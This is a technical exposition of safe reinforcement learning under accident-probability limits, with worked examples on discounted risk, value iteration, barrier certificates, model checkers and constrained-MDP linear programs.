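A policy can have an accident in every run and remain within the budget, as long as the accident happens at step 299 or later. An agent can also lower its discounted cost by postponing an accident, even if the accident remains just as likely.

Geibel and Wysotzki note that the discounted risk is never larger than the true risk and gives more weight to errors in the near future. They still consider it because their learning algorithm is certain to converge in a finite MDP if reward and risk have the same discount factor. They therefore learn with the discounted risk and use the undiscounted risk to check the limit. They tried this on a 6 × 6 grid with forbidden squares along two edges, where 21 per cent of moves went in a wrong direction. In this test, the agent learned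 the same policy as with the undiscounted risk.

The discounted risk is the probability of a different event, an accident before the run ends at random. If every step has probability 1 − γ of being the last, the run reaches step t with probability γᵗ, which is the weight that discounting gives to an accident at that step. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) uses this interpretation for its discounted safety value, which equals the probability that the agent stays safe until the random end. With γ = 0.99, a run lasts about 100 steps on average, so the discounted risk is the right quantity for a task that has a 1 per cent chance of being cancelled at each step. A delivery robot that has to continue until it reaches its goal faces a higher risk than the discounted value.

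A designer who wants to keep the discount can tighten the budget. An unsafe step at or before step T adds at least γᵀ to the discounted cost, so a budget of pγᵀ on the expected discounted cost keeps the probability of an accident up to step T at or below p, with no guarantee after that. Paternain and colleagues prove an equivalent result. For p = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the budget is 0.018 for 100 steps and 0.00033 for 500.

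For tasks with a fixed horizon, Mestres and colleagues build the budget into the cost. In the notation used here, an unsafe state costs 1 − p/(T + 1), a safe state costs −p/(T + 1), and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, this is the limit E[N] ≤ p again, so the accident probability is at most p. With discounting, they prove that it is at most p times the factor

(1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ)γᵀ).

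For T = 100 and γ = 0.99, the factor is 1.72, so a nominal limit of 5 per cent guarantees only a limit of 8.6 per cent. For 500 steps, the length of the humanoid robot's training episodes in the paper, the same γ would give a factor of about 30, and the bound would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. Dividing p by the factor in the cost function restores the original guarantee but makes the limit stricter. Mestres and colleagues stress that the two formulations are not equivalent even without discounting, because a policy can satisfy the probability limit and violate the cost limit.

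### What a "high-probability" guarantee may refer to

"Safe with high probability" can refer to the probability that expected cost stays within a limit, rather than the probability of avoiding an accident. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for an agent that does not know how its environment behaves. The algorithm draws many possible models of the environment and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is below a tightened limit in all of them. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost is at most the limit d in every training episode.

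The probability here describes the learner's information, as the confidence parameter does in p-safe learning. With δ = 0.01, there is at least a 98 per cent chance that all the policies meet the budget. The budget limits only the average cost, so if the cost counts collisions and d = 1, a policy that collides exactly once in every run meets it. In the 2024 algorithm by Mazumdar and colleagues, by contrast, the confidence level applies to a limit on the accident probability.

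Markov's inequality does give a weaker guarantee for single runs. If the expected cost is at most d, no more than 10 per cent of runs can have a cost of 10d or more. To conclude that at most 5 per cent of runs have a collision, the designer must limit the expected number of collisions to 0.05 per run.

### The case for expected-cost limits

Some harms vary in severity. In a test with a remote-controlled race car, Vignola and colleagues set the cost equal to the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions with an obstacle. Brushing against a tyre then has a lower cost than hitting it at full speed, whereas p-safety treats the two alike. For harms that accumulate, such as wear or pollution, the operator may want to limit the total, and there may be no single event to call an accident.

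A graded cost also gives the agent more to learn from. In simulated driving, Tomashevskiy bases the cost on the distance to other vehicles, because collisions are rare in short simulations but near-collisions are common enough to measure. Mestres and colleagues found that training with the exact probability constraint tended to stall, possibly because the signal was too sparse, so they used a smoothed version of their cost instead.

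A limit on expected cost is also mathematically convenient. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, the agent can treat r − λc as a single reward, where λ is the weight on cost, and maximise it with an ordinary algorithm. If an agent tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose between two policies, its expected cost is the average of theirs, so if both policies are within the limit, the mixture is too. This convexity makes it possible to find the best policy for a known finite MDP by linear programming. Paternain and colleagues show that, if the agent can represent a rich enough class of policies, choosing the right λ loses almost nothing compared with imposing the limit directly. For the probability limit, Chen and colleagues prove only that the loss is at most λpT/(T + 1), the same amount as in their reward bound.

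The probability of a first accident is also an expected cost, so p-safety has these advantages too if the run ends on entering U or the state includes the flag. If neither condition holds, a designer has fewer methods available. In their 2024 survey, Wachi and colleagues list more than twenty algorithms for expected-cost limits and four for limits on the probability of any violation within a fixed horizon. They recommend existing open-source software as the easiest starting point, but most of its algorithms are not designed for such probability limits.

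### Rare but very severe accidents

A designer who limits both the accident probability and the expected cost can still miss a difference in how bad the worst accidents are. Suppose one policy has an accident costing 100 in 1 per cent of its runs. A second has an accident costing 10 in 0.9 per cent of its runs and one costing 910 in 0.1 per cent. Both have an accident probability of 1 per cent and an expected cost of 1, but the second policy's worst accident costs about nine times as much as the first's.

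Limiting the variance of the reward, another common way to control risk, does not necessarily make an agent safer, because an agent that fails reliably also has a predictable reward. Geibel and Wysotzki found in their grid experiment that a policy that headed for the forbidden squares as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goals as fast as possible.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst runs, for instance the worst 0.1 per cent. At that level it is 100 for the first policy and 910 for the second. The designer has to choose the level carefully, because both policies average 100 over the worst 1 per cent of runs. A stricter level also requires more data, because only ten of 10,000 test runs belong to the worst 0.1 per cent.

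## Computing the risk of a fixed policy from a known model

After choosing p, the designer checks whether a given policy meets the limit. If the transition probabilities are known, solving a set of linear equations gives the exact safety function, even if runs can return to earlier states and there are infinitely many trajectories.

### One equation for each living state

A fixed policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. For living states x and y, let Q(x, y) be the probability of moving from x to y in one step under the policy, and let κ(x) be the probability of moving from x to the unsafe set U in one step. The quantity κ(x) is the one-step risk averaged over the policy's actions.

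One of three things happens at the next step. With probability κ(x), the process enters U, and the accident has occurred. It may instead enter the goal set E, after which no accident counts. Otherwise it moves to a living state y, and because the process is Markov, the probability of an accident from there is S(y) regardless of the path so far. Therefore

S(x) = κ(x) + Σ_{y∈H} Q(x, y) S(y),

or S = κ + QS in matrix form, with S = 1 on U and S = 0 on E. Mathematicians call this a Dirichlet problem: the values on the boundary are given, and every value inside is an average of its neighbours. The steady temperature of a metal plate with fixed temperatures along its edges solves a problem of the same kind.

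The sum must cover only living states. Both reinforcement learning papers by Mazumdar and colleagues write the sum without a range. Including U, where S = 1, would count the one-step risk twice.

Suppose the agent in the five-state example chooses between its two actions with equal probability in every state. From state 3 it enters state 4, the unsafe state, with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and otherwise reaches the goal. From state 2 it enters state 4 with probability 0.4 and moves to state 3 with probability 0.1. From state 1 it moves to states 2 and 3 with probability 0.5 each. Working backwards,

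S(3) = 0.4,
S(2) = 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44,
S(1) = 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.42.

An agent that always takes the risky action 1 in states 2 and 3 has S = 0.8 in all three living states, whatever it does in state 1. If it always takes action 2 in states 2 and 3, S = 0 everywhere.

The random policy's risk is 0.42, slightly above the average of these two values. The average, 0.4, is the probability of an accident for an agent that tosses one coin at the start of the run and then takes either action 1 throughout or action 2 throughout. The random policy's risk is higher because it tosses a new coin in every state, so an agent that takes the safe action in state 2 may still take the risky one in state 3.

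### Expected visits and the Green operator

Moving QS to the left-hand side gives (I − Q)S = κ, where I is the identity matrix. If the process is certain to leave the living set, the solution is

S = Gκ, with G = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …

The entry of Qᵏ for states x and y is the probability that a run from x is in y after k steps and has not left the living set. Summing Qᵏ over k gives G, whose entry for x and y is the expected number of visits to y before the run leaves, counting the start as a visit. Wisniewski and Bujorianu call G the occupation operator, or Green operator.

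For the random policy, the row of G for state 1 is (1, 0.5, 0.55). The agent visits state 1 once, state 2 in half of its runs and state 3 in 55 per cent of them. Multiplying visits by the risk per visit gives S(1) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.42.

This calculation also shows that state 2 contributes 0.2 to the risk and state 3 contributes 0.22. If an engineer could shift 0.1 of state 3's transition probability from state 4 to the goal, the total risk from state 1 would fall by 0.055.

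The same matrix G also gives the policy's expected total reward when κ is replaced by the average reward in each state. Under the random policy these averages are 1, 1.5 and 2.5, so the expected total from state 1 is 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.55 × 2.5 = 3.125.

### Solving the equations by iteration

For large models it is often easier to start with a guess S₀ and repeatedly apply

S_{n+1} = κ + QS_n.

This is value iteration, the standard method for computing expected rewards, applied to the safety function. If the guess is 0 everywhere, S_n(x) is the probability that a run from x has an accident within n steps. If the guess is 1, S_n(x) is the probability that the run has had an accident or is still in the living set after n steps. The true value lies between the two. For the random policy, the values for states 1, 2 and 3 are:

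| Iteration | Starting from 0 | Starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0.4, 0.4 | 1, 0.5, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.44, 0.4 | 0.45, 0.44, 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.42, 0.44, 0.4 | 0.42, 0.44, 0.4 |

Both sequences are exact after three iterations because no run lasts longer than three steps. If the process can stay in a state, the iteration only approaches the answer. In the chain by Bujorianu and colleagues, for example, state 2 has the risk of 1/6 described earlier. From there the process enters the unsafe set with probability 0.1 and stays with probability 0.4. From state 1 it stays with probability 0.3, moves to state 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise reaches the goal, so S(1) = (0.4/0.7) × 1/6 = 2/21, or about 0.095. Iterating from 0, the first four values for state 2 are 0.1, 0.14, 0.156 and 0.1624. The gap between the lower and upper sequences in that state is 0.4ⁿ, the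 probability that the run is still there after n steps, and it falls below one millionth after 16 iterations.

Stopping the iteration when the values barely change can greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose there is one living state, from which the process enters U with probability 0.0000005, reaches the goal with the same probability and otherwise stays. The true risk is one half. Starting from 0, the first iteration changes the value by only 0.0000005, so a program that stops at changes below one millionth would report a risk of 0.0000005.

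Interval iteration avoids this error by computing both sequences and stopping when they are close. According to *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021), programs often stop when the relative difference is at most 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁶. In the one-state example, the gap takes about 14 million iterations to fall to 10⁻⁶, although the equation can be solved in one line. The number of iterations depends on how long runs last as well as on the number of states.

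### The safest policy

To find the lowest risk that any policy can achieve, one takes the best action at each step of the recursion:

S*(x) = min_a [ κ(x, a) + Σ_{y∈H} P(x, a, y) S*(y) ].

This is a Bellman equation from dynamic programming, with accident probability in place of cost. In the altered five-state example, action 2 is still the safer choice in state 3, with a risk of 0.01, so S*(3) = 0.01. In state 2, action 1 has a risk of 0.8 and action 2 has a risk of 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. In state 1, action 1 has a risk of 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0028 and action 2 has a risk of 0.0092, so the agent should take action 1.

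One deterministic policy is safest from every starting state, so the designer never has to trade safety from one state for safety from another. This is no longer true when the aim is to maximise reward within a risk limit, and that problem requires other methods.

Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the highest risk of any policy. In the original example, this is 0.8 from every living state. If the highest risk from a state is at most p, the agent can explore freely from there without breaking the limit. No policy can meet the limit from a state whose lowest risk exceeds p.

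### When the process can circle forever

The equation S = κ + QS has a single solution only if the process is certain to leave the living set. Suppose that from state a the process enters U with probability 0.1, reaches the goal with probability 0.4 and moves to state w with probability 0.5. From w it always returns to w. The equations are

S(w) = S(w) and S(a) = 0.1 + 0.5 S(w).

Every value of S(w) between 0 and 1 satisfies the equations, and S(a) can be anything from 0.1 to 0.6. The correct values are S(w) = 0 and S(a) = 0.1, because a run that loops in w forever never has an accident. The formula S = Gκ also fails, since the expected number of visits to w is infinite.

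Iteration from 0 still finds the right solution, and iteration from 1 gives S(a) = 0.6. The safety function is the smallest nonnegative solution. To prove this, let s be any nonnegative solution, so that s ≥ S₀ = 0. If s ≥ S_n, then s = κ + Qs ≥ κ + QS_n = S_{n+1}. By induction, s ≥ S_n for every n. Since the S_n rise to the true accident probability, s is at least that probability, which is the safety function.

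The same holds for the lowest and highest risk over all policies. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) builds on this fact. Its formulation does not set the value at the goal to 0 in advance, and a value of 1 in every state is always a solution too.

For a fixed policy, a search through the possible transitions finds every state from which U is unreachable. Setting S = 0 in those states leaves a single solution, and iteration then converges to it from any starting guess.

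The starting guess also matters when computing the safest policy. Suppose a robot has only one living state, where it can wait or go. Waiting keeps it there, and going leads to U or the goal with probability one half each. The lowest risk is 0, since the robot can wait forever. Iteration from 0 gives this answer, but iteration from 1 gives 0.5, the risk of a robot that is certain to finish. Wisniewski and Bujorianu state in *Safe Dynamic Programming* that the recursion converges from any nonnegative guess if at least one policy is certain to leave the living set. The robot is a counterexample, because the policy "go" meets their condition. Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) make the stronger assumption that the process leaves the living set under every deterministic policy, which excludes such cases.

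When policies can wait forever, interval iteration for the lowest risk must first find the states from which some policy never enters U. For the highest risk, it must also remove end components, which are groups of states where some policy can keep the process forever. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) notes that this takes extra memory, which is often already scarce for large models.

### Barrier certificates

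A designer who only needs to know that the risk is below p can use an upper bound instead of the exact value. A barrier certificate is a function h on the states that gives such a bound. It must satisfy three conditions:

- h is nonnegative everywhere.
- h is at least 1 on U.
- In every living state x, the average of h after one step is at most h(x).

Then S(x) ≤ h(x) in every living state, by the same induction as before. Because h is at least 1 on U and nonnegative on E, its average after one step is at least κ + Qh, so the third condition implies h ≥ κ + Qh. The induction starts from h ≥ 0 = S₀. If h ≥ S_n, then h ≥ κ + Qh ≥ κ + QS_n = S_{n+1}. Therefore h ≥ S_n for every n, and so h ≥ S. The proof does not require the process to leave the living set.

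The quantity h behaves like the fortune of a gambler who plays a fair or unfavourable game and cannot borrow. A gambler who starts with 0.1 reaches 1 with probability at most 0.1, since otherwise the average fortune would rise. Probabilists call such a process a supermartingale. *Safety of Stochastic Systems* proves the bound for continuous time using the corresponding inequality.

In the five-state example, one certificate for the random policy is h = 0.5 in states 1, 2 and 3, h = 1 in state 4 and h = 0 at the goal. We can check it by computing the average of h after one step, without solving any equations. The average is 0.5 from state 1, 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45 from state 2 and 0.4 from state 3. None of these exceeds 0.5, so the policy is p-safe for p = 0.5 from every living state.

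The bound is loose because h falls on average by 0.05 on a step from state 2 and by 0.1 on a step from state 3. Multiplying each drop by the expected number of visits to that state, starting from state 1, and adding the results gives 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.08, which is the difference between the bound of 0.5 and the true risk of 0.42. If the process is certain to leave the living set, and h is exactly 1 on U and 0 on E, the error equals the expected total drop before the process leaves.

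A function can lie above S without being a certificate. For their chain, Bujorianu and colleagues offer h(1) = 0.1 and h(2) = 0.2, with h = 1 in the unsafe state. Both values are above the true risks of 0.095 and 0.167, but the average of h after one step from state 1 is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.11, which is more than h(1). Raising h(1) to 0.12 fixes the example, since the average is then 0.116.

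The paper also gives a linear program that finds the certificate with the lowest bound for a chosen set of starting states. On a finite chain this bound is exact, because S itself satisfies all three conditions. Solving the linear equations is usually simpler, so certificates are mainly useful for checking someone else's answer or for systems with too many states to list.

### A test that needs only one-step probabilities

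The simplest certificate has the same value p in every living state, with 1 on U and 0 on E. Let ℓ(x) be the probability of reaching the goal at the next step. The process stays in the living set with probability 1 − κ(x) − ℓ(x), so the condition on the average becomes

κ(x) + p(1 − κ(x) − ℓ(x)) ≤ p,

which rearranges to

κ(x) ≤ q ℓ(x), with q = p/(1 − p).

This is the rule for individual steps introduced earlier, which *Safe Dynamic Programming* calls q-relative safety. It implies p-safety because a constant certificate is a valid certificate. The preprint's proof relies on every run reaching either U or E, but the certificate argument does not.

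The converse fails. The preprint states its lemma with "only if", but its proof shows "if". In the two-state counterexample, whose states have risks of 0.1 and 0, the constant 0.1 is not a certificate, because its average after one step from the first state is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The function equal to 0.1 in the first state and 0 in the second is a certificate, and it proves that the chain is 0.1-safe.

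How much the rule overstates the risk depends on the model. A state passes if p is at least κ/(κ + ℓ), the fraction of exits from that state that are accidents. Under the random policy in the five-state example, this fraction is highest in state 2, at 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.444. The highest true risk is 0.44, so the rule is almost exact. It is exact in the preprint's own example, where every run passes through one particular state and can leave the living set only from there.

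The preprint first defines the rule with a strict inequality, κ < qℓ, but later uses κ ≤ qℓ. The strict version needs correcting because a state from which the process can reach neither U nor E in one step would always fail it, since both sides are 0. This affects state 1 of the five-state example and two of the three living states in the preprint's example.

The rule treats each state separately. This lets an agent choose the best-rewarded actions from those that pass in each state, but it also excludes some p-safe policies.

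### Continuous states and polynomial certificates

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so there is no finite list of equations to solve, but a certificate can still be written as a formula. In continuous time, the third condition becomes Lh ≤ 0, where L is the generator of the process and Lh(x) is the average rate at which h changes as the process leaves x.

Wisniewski and Bujorianu illustrate this with Brownian motion, the random motion of a particle with no preferred direction. The particle starts inside a disc of radius 10, at least 5 units from the centre. The unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 at the same centre, and leaving the large disc counts as reaching the goal. The function h(x) = 100 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the centre, satisfies Lh = −2 everywhere. Since h is at least 99 in the unsafe disc and at most 75 at the starting points, dividing h by 99 gives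 a certificate with a bound of 75/99, or about 0.76.

The bound is valid but far from tight. The exact probability from distance 5 is ln(10/5)/ln(10), or 0.30. A polynomial of higher degree can approximate the logarithm more closely and give a tighter bound.

To search for such polynomials, the designer describes the starting, unsafe and living sets by polynomial inequalities, and a program looks for coefficients of h that satisfy each condition. Checking that a polynomial is nonnegative on a set is hard in general, but a sum of squares is never negative. The program therefore requires each expression that must be nonnegative to be a sum of squares, plus terms that are nonnegative on the set concerned. This turns the search into semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation for which efficient solvers exist. *Safety of Stochastic Systems* proves that the lowest bound over all certificates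 equals the highest true risk in the starting set, but the best polynomial of a fixed degree may give a higher bound.

Solvers work with rounded numbers, so their answers need checking. In the paper's numerical example, a particle switches at random between the drifts (1, 1.4) and (1.4, 1), with added noise. It starts within 1 unit of the origin, and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 centred at (5, 5). The paper gives the highest accident probability as 0.28. A rough calculation suggests this is much too low. The average drift, (1.2, 1.2), points from the origin to the centre of the disc. A typical run arrives after about 4.2 time units, when noise has spread the runs sideways with a standard deviation of about 1. About two thirds of runs from the origin should hit the disc, so a valid certificate could not give a bound as low as 0.28.

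Wisniewski and colleagues use a related method for hybrid systems. Their program searches for measures rather than a certificate. These measures describe how much time the process spends in each region and where it leaves, and they are the continuous counterparts of the visit counts in G. A computer cannot store a full measure, so it stores a finite list of moments, which are averages of products of the state variables. As the list grows, the results converge to the exact optimum.

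Both methods require much more computation as the number of variables grows. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n + d)!/(n! d!) possible terms. For degree 10, that is 66 terms with two variables and 184,756 with ten. Wisniewski and colleagues therefore recommend their method for systems with few variables, unless the problem's structure lets the solver ignore most of the terms.

### Probabilistic model checkers

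Existing software can do most of this computation for finite models. A probabilistic model checker takes a description of an MDP and a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) describes the methods behind PRISM, one of the best-known of these programs. PRISM's "until" operator can express p-safety directly, as the requirement that the probability of "not at the goal until unsafe" be at most p.

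*Verification* of an MDP means checking whether every policy meets the requirement, so the program computes the highest risk. *Strategy synthesis* means finding one policy that meets it, so computing the lowest risk is enough. With p = 0.5, the five-state example fails verification because its highest risk is 0.8, but synthesis succeeds. To check a single policy, the user gives the program the Markov chain that the policy produces.

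Model checkers can solve a linear program, repeatedly improve a policy until it is optimal, or use value iteration. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that most tools use value iteration because it scales best to large models. Each iteration needs only one pass through the transitions with nonzero probability, whereas solving the equations by Gaussian elimination can take time proportional to the cube of the number of states.

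A mistake in the software could make an unsafe policy look safe. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore extended another model checker, Storm, to produce a certificate with each result. The certificates for upper bounds are barrier certificates adapted to MDPs. If the condition on the average holds for every action, the bound applies to every policy. In the five-state example, a value of 0.8 in each living state proves that no policy has a risk above 0.8. A separate program checks the certificate with exact fractions, and they proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that this checker is correct. Checking certificates also helped them find bugs in their own additions to Storm.

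Proving that a policy is *not* p-safe requires a lower bound on its risk, which takes more work than an upper bound. The certificate must satisfy the reversed inequality, h ≤ κ + Qh, and also show that the process can reach U from every living state with a positive bound. Without the second condition, a value of 1 in the circling state w of the earlier example would be accepted, although the risk there is 0. Chatterjee and colleagues meet this condition by assigning each state an upper limit on its distance from U.

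Ordinary rounding can invalidate a certificate even when the algorithm is correct. Storm can instead round up when computing an upper bound and down when computing a lower one, which keeps the bounds valid but may prevent them from meeting.

The time needed to check a p-safety requirement grows polynomially with the size of the MDP, according to Kwiatkowska and colleagues. But the size of the MDP grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state, a problem known as state-space explosion. For example, on a Pac-Man board with 100 squares, Pac-Man and one ghost can each face in four directions, so each has 400 possible configurations. With one piece of food, which can be on any of the 100 squares, there are 16 million states. Adding a second ghost raises the number to 6.4 billion.

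## Finding the best policy within the risk limit

Usually many policies meet a given limit, and the designer wants the one that earns the most. If J_π(x₀) is the expected total reward of policy π from the starting state x₀, the problem is

maximise J_π(x₀) subject to S_π(x₀) ≤ p.

When the model is known, a linear program solves this problem exactly. Its unknowns are expected numbers of visits, and the designer calculates the action probabilities from them.

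### A linear program over expected visits

The occupation measure γ(x, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in the living state x before the run ends. As with the Green operator, expected reward and accident probability are both weighted sums of these visits, with weights r(x, a) and κ(x, a). In their 2024 paper, Mazumdar and colleagues use this to write the problem as

maximise Σ_{x,a} γ(x, a) r(x, a)

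subject to

- γ(x, a) ≥ 0 for every living state x and action a,
- Σ_a γ(y, a) = 1[y = x₀] + Σ_{x∈H} Σ_a γ(x, a) P(x, a, y) for every living state y,
- Σ_{x,a} γ(x, a) κ(x, a) ≤ p.

The second condition is flow balance. The expected number of visits to y equals the expected number of arrivals from living states plus 1[y = x₀], which is 1 if the run starts at y and 0 otherwise. For weak p-safety, the designer replaces this term with μ(y), the probability of starting at y.

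The solution gives the policy

π(a | x) = γ(x, a) / Σ_b γ(x, b),

the share of visits to x on which the agent takes a. If the agent never visits x, any action will do.

If every policy is certain to leave the living set, this policy produces exactly the expected visits in the solution, because the flow-balance equations for a fixed policy have only one solution. The expected visits of policies with memory also satisfy flow balance, so these policies cannot do better. For example, one agent in the previous section tosses a coin once at the start and then always takes action 1 or always takes action 2. It has the same expected visits as a memoryless policy that takes action 1 with probability 0.5 in state 1, 0.9 in state 2 and about 0.098 in state 3. Both policies have a risk of 0.4 and the same expected reward.

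The linear program has one variable for each pair of living state and action. This is manageable for small models, but the Pac-Man board with 16 million states would need 64 million variables if there are four moves. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say they looked beyond linear programming because of its limited scaling.

### The five-state example at p = 0.5

Suppose the agent starts in state 1 and takes action 1 there with probability θ. In state 2 it takes the cautious action 2, and in state 3 the risky action 1. It then visits state 2 with probability 0.1 + 0.8θ and state 3 with probability 0.92 − 0.64θ. Its risk and reward are

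S(1) = 0.8 × (0.92 − 0.64θ) = 0.736 − 0.512θ,

J(1) = 1 + (0.1 + 0.8θ) + 4 × (0.92 − 0.64θ) = 4.78 − 1.76θ.

The risk and the expected reward both fall as θ rises, so the agent should use the smallest θ that meets the limit. Setting the risk to 0.5 gives θ = 0.4609375 and an expected reward of 3.96875, the optimum that Mazumdar and colleagues report. At this θ, the agent visits state 3 in 62.5 per cent of runs, which gives a risk of 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

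The best deterministic policy with a risk of at most 0.5 earns only 3.02. It takes action 1 in state 1 and has a risk of 0.224, less than half the limit. The next riskier option, action 2 in state 1, has a risk of 0.736, which is over the limit. Randomising between the two actions gives a risk between these values. With a single risk limit, there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state.

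The optimal policy's risk equals the limit, as it must whenever a looser limit would increase the reward. This leaves no margin for errors in the model. If the risky action in state 3 led to an accident with probability 0.82 instead of 0.8, the total risk would rise to 0.5125, which exceeds the limit.

### The price of risk

Raising p by a small amount Δ lets θ fall by Δ/0.512, which increases the reward by 1.76Δ/0.512 = 3.4375Δ. The coefficient 3.4375 is the Lagrange multiplier λ of the risk limit. At p = 0.5, permitting one more percentage point of risk increases the reward by about 0.034.

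The price also proves that the policy is optimal. Suppose the agent pays λκ(x, a) for each action, so that the risky action in states 2 and 3 costs 0.8 × 3.4375 = 2.75. Ordinary dynamic programming then gives the best net value v from each state:

v(3) = max(4 − 2.75, 1) = 1.25,

v(2) = max(2 − 2.75, 1 + 0.2 × 1.25) = 1.25,

v(1) = 1 + 1.25 = 2.25.

So no policy can have J(1) − λS(1) above 2.25. A policy with risk at most 0.5 therefore has reward at most 2.25 + 3.4375 × 0.5 = 3.96875, which the policy above achieves.

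With this penalty, both actions in state 1 have the same net value because states 2 and 3 are both worth 1.25. Dynamic programming can find the penalty and the tie, but only the risk limit determines how often the agent should take each action.

The expected reward given up to reduce risk depends on the limit p. Four of the eight deterministic policies are optimal for some limit. When the limit falls between the risks of two adjacent policies among these four, the optimum is a mixture of the two.

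| Actions in states 1, 2, 3 | Risk from state 1 | Expected reward | Price of risk up to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 2.18 | 3.75 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.224 | 3.02 | 3.4375 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.736 | 4.78 | 0.3125 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 4.80 | 0 |

The return gained from allowing a little more risk never rises as the limit loosens, because the agent first takes the risks that add the most return per unit of risk. Above 0.736, extra risk adds little, so a designer who had set p = 0.8 could tighten it to 0.736 and lose only 0.02 in return.

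The table also shows why a fixed penalty for accidents is a poor substitute for a limit. With a penalty of 3.4, the agent chooses the policy with a risk of 0.736, and with a penalty of 3.5, it chooses the one with a risk of 0.224. No penalty makes it prefer a policy with a risk of 0.5 to both of these. An algorithm that adjusts the penalty until the limit holds may therefore alternate between the two policies, and has to average them to reach the optimum.

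### When the agent can leave the unsafe set

Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2023) use two occupation measures for runs that continue after an accident, and Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) adopt them. The measure γ counts visits before the run first enters U, and β counts visits from that entry until the run reaches the goal. The objective includes both measures, but the risk limit is still Σγκ ≤ p.

The 2026 paper then calculates a single policy from the sum γ + β, and this policy can break the risk limit. Suppose a robot has to cross a passage where it has an accident with probability 0.1. Either way, it then reaches a junction. There the safe action gives a reward of 1, and the risky action gives a reward of 2 but leads to another accident with probability 0.5. The run ends at the goal after either action.

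With p = 0.1, the risk of an accident in the passage already equals the limit. In the program's solution, the robot takes the safe action at the junction if it has had no accident and the risky action if it has. It reaches the junction without an accident with probability 0.9, so under the policy from the combined measure it takes the risky action with probability 0.1, whether or not it has had an accident. The accident probability is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.145.

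The agent can fix this by using γ's action probabilities before the first accident and β's afterwards. This requires only the one-bit flag from the expected-cost construction. The agent then earns 1.1 on average at the junction, while the best memoryless policy within the limit earns 1. The problem does not appear in the paper's simulations because they use the five-state example, where the unsafe state is terminal and β is therefore zero.

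### When the agent can wait forever

The argument that memory is unnecessary also fails if some policies never leave the living set. In *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) maximise the probability of reaching the goal subject to a limit on the probability of an accident. Their example has one living state, where the agent can wait or go. Waiting changes nothing. In one version, going leads to the goal with probability 0.099 and to an accident with probability 0.001, and otherwise leaves the agent where it is.

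Under a memoryless policy that goes with any positive probability, the agent keeps trying until the run ends, so its total risk is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. With a limit of 0.0099, the only permitted memoryless policy is to wait forever, which never reaches the goal. But the agent can instead make one random choice at the start, to always go with probability 0.99 and otherwise to always wait. Its risk is then exactly 0.0099, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.9801.

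Omidi and colleagues find such policies in general by solving a linear program with two sets of variables, one for the long-run share of time in each state and one for the route there. The agent starts with the route policy. In each state with a positive long-run share z and route flow y, it switches permanently to the long-run policy with probability z/(z + y). In a six-state example with an accident risk limit of 0.15, the combined policy reaches the goal with probability 0.537. The long-run policy alone stays within the limit but reaches the goal with probability only 0.383, while the route policy alone exceeds the limit with a risk of 0.1875.

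### Why the best action depends on the starting state

Ordinary dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle of optimality: an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it leads to. This principle can fail when there is a risk limit. The table gives the optimal probability of action 1 in the five-state example when p = 0.5 applies only to the starting state.

| Starting state | In state 1 | In state 2 | In state 3 | Expected reward |
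|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.461 | 0 | 1 | 3.969 |
| 2 | never visited | 0.531 | 1 | 1.906 |
| 3 | never visited | never visited | 0.625 | 2.875 |

An agent that starts in state 1 always takes the risky action in state 3 and has an 80 per cent chance of an accident from there. An agent that starts in state 3 may take it only 62.5 per cent of the time. The situation in state 3 is the same, but the first agent has already run the chance of going to state 2, where its risk would have been only 0.16. On leaving state 1, it moves to state 2 with probability 0.46875 and to state 3 with probability 0.53125, and

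0.46875 × 0.16 + 0.53125 × 0.8 = 0.5.

Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) cite Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) for the general claim that the principle does not hold. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) describes Haviv's example, in which the system must spend at most 12.5 per cent of its time in bad states, averaged over runs. Half of all runs go to a region where that share is 20 per cent, whatever the controller does. In the other half, the controller can choose a region with a share of 10 per cent and a high reward, or a safer one with half the reward. Choosing the high-reward region brings the average to 15 per cent, which is over the limit, so the controller must choose the safer one. A controller that started at the decision point could choose the high-reward region, because its 10 per cent share is within the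 limit.

Chong and colleagues show that a form of Bellman's principle still holds if the limit changes as the process runs. In Haviv's example, half of the runs contribute 10 percentage points to the average, which leaves 2.5 for the other half, or a limit of 5 per cent at the decision point. The controller's choice is optimal under that limit. Likewise, the optimal policy from state 1 in the five-state example is optimal from state 2 with a limit of 0.16 and from state 3 with a limit of 0.8.

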